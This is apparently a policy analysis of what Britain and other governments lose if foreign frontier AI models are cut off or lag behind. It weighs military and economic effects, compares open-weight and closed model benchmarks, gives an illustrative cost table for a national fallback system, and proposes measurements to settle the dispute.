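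How much an army loses by using a weaker model depends on the job. The quality needed for translating intercepted messages, planning supplies and drafting reports is fairly stable, and drones usually carry small models that work without a connection. When an army chooses targets or plans operations, it is competing with its enemy, so an enemy with better AI could have an advantage, though nobody has published evidence that a few months' lead in language models has decided such a contest. For most armed forces, a somewhat weaker model that stays available is probably worth more than the best model if it can be shut off from abroad. They could use both, provided that no essential task works only with the foreign one.

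### The economy and the Cabinet Office review

In August 2026 the Cabinet Office told Britain's business department to urgently assess how losing access to frontier models would harm the country's consumers and companies. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026) describes the Financial Times report on this order. One part of the review covers the harm to British companies if they go even a few weeks without a new model while foreign competitors use it. The other covers whether foreign users of the newest models could exploit flaws in British systems before anyone repairs them. The review was due to finish within weeks, but by early December the government had not published any results.

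The economic argument assumes that businesses adopt new models at launch, which only some do. Woodward and Rogoyski report that work stopped mid-task in June at companies using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in their production systems. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have rebuilt much of their work around it. A large company that spends a year introducing AI would hardly notice a month's delay in one model.

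Open-weight models can already do much of the work that companies pay for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Scores reported by Mozilla, mostly from vendor-run tests, put Kimi K3 first in a blind comparison of website code and within half a point of OpenAI's Sol on command-line tasks.

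Closed models keep a clearer lead in professional work such as reports and analysis. Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3 in this work, which implies that graders would prefer its output about 63 times in 100. A consultancy competing for contracts would want that advantage, but a ministry drafting routine letters might not pay much for it. Closed models are also better at finding details in very long documents. In one test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89 per cent of the scattered facts, compared with 41 per cent for DeepSeek V4-Pro. That difference would matter to a court or a tax office.

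No published forecast estimates the cost of a lag of a few months, but two are close enough to show the range. Public First's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, which Microsoft commissioned, estimates that a five-year delay in rolling out AI would reduce its contribution to the British economy in 2035 by over £150 billion. Spread evenly over the five years, that is £2.5 billion for each month of delay, or £10 billion a year for a country four months behind. This is a high estimate of the loss from using weaker models, since Microsoft sells AI services and a slow roll-out is not the same as using a slightly older model.

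The consultancy BCG expects AI to add between £400 billion and £1 trillion to British output over a decade. Its estimates assume that models gain no new abilities. On that assumption, Britain could in principle get the whole gain from existing models, and staying permanently four months behind the newest ones would cost it close to nothing. The true cost depends on how much new models add and how quickly companies use them, and BCG's estimates were not designed to measure either.

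### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a government with 100,000 officials uses closed foreign models, and that they save each official half an hour a day, worth $20. The government gains $2 million per working day. It can estimate what it stands to lose from a cut-off as follows:

Expected yearly loss = chance of a cut-off in a year × working days without access × loss per day

The example assumes a one-in-five chance each year that the government loses access to every closed model. Its fallback is a national system with about $47 million of racks, running an open-weight model that delivers 90 per cent of the benefit. Buildings and networks double the initial cost. Spread over four years of use, and with electricity and a small staff added, the system costs about $35 million a year. All these numbers are illustrative.

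| Case | Chance in a year | Working days | Loss per day | Expected yearly loss | Loss the fallback prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 18-day outage like June's | 20% | 12 | $2m | $4.8m | $4.3m |
| The same outage, but critical services also stop | 20% | 12 | $20m | $48m | $43m |
| A year-long cut-off | 20% | 250 | $2m | $100m | $90m |
| A permanent lag, with only the weaker model | 100% | 250 | $0.2m | $50m | None |

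For an outage as short as June's, the fallback costs about eight times as much as it saves, and officials could write their own summaries for twelve days. The June outage would have cost less than the figure in the table because Anthropic's older models stayed on. At these rates, the fallback saves more than it costs only if a cut-off lasts at least 97 working days (more than four months) or if the daily loss is above $16 million. The second condition is easier to meet, since a hospital or power company that relied on one model for an essential system might lose that much in a day. A government could therefore start with a much smaller fallback for critical services only.

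The permanent lag costs the government $50 million every year even without an outage, because the model it uses is always 10 per cent less useful. A fallback cannot reduce that loss because it is the weaker model. A joint laboratory might not help either, if it started further behind the frontier than open-weight models already are. Only access to the better models would reduce the loss quickly, so the case for negotiating gets stronger as the loss grows.

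Security losses could outweigh everything in the table. If weaker defences raised the yearly chance of a $5 billion attack by one percentage point, the expected loss would rise by another $50 million a year. Nobody knows how much, if at all, a four-month lag raises that chance.

### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

The Cabinet Office could use its own pilots to test the security question. Its staff could run Kimi K3.1 Pro over copies of the government's systems from before the repairs and count how many of the thousand vulnerabilities it finds. They would need to weight the results by severity, because a raw count would overrate a model that found 95 per cent of the vulnerabilities but missed the one that gave access to the payroll system.

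Evidence about which models attackers use matters as much, and incident investigators could record it where they can tell. If most attackers rely on open-weight models, a defender with the same model is not behind them. Leicht's concern is justified if attackers mainly use stolen or jailbroken access to the newest closed models, because the defender would then have a weaker model than they do.

For office work, AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study of how much AI models raise workers' productivity in common tasks. A second round could give half the participants a frontier model and half an open-weight one, without telling them which they had. That would replace the 10 per cent assumed above with a measured figure.

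Effects on whole companies are harder to isolate, but staggered releases allow a natural comparison. For some weeks in the summer of 2026, only a small group of partners, apparently all American, had access to GPT-5.6. Researchers could compare how quickly those organisations and similar ones abroad repaired software or finished projects during that period. The UK government is planning an AI Economics Institute to gather such evidence, and the institute's prospectus describes Britain as a net importer of AI services.
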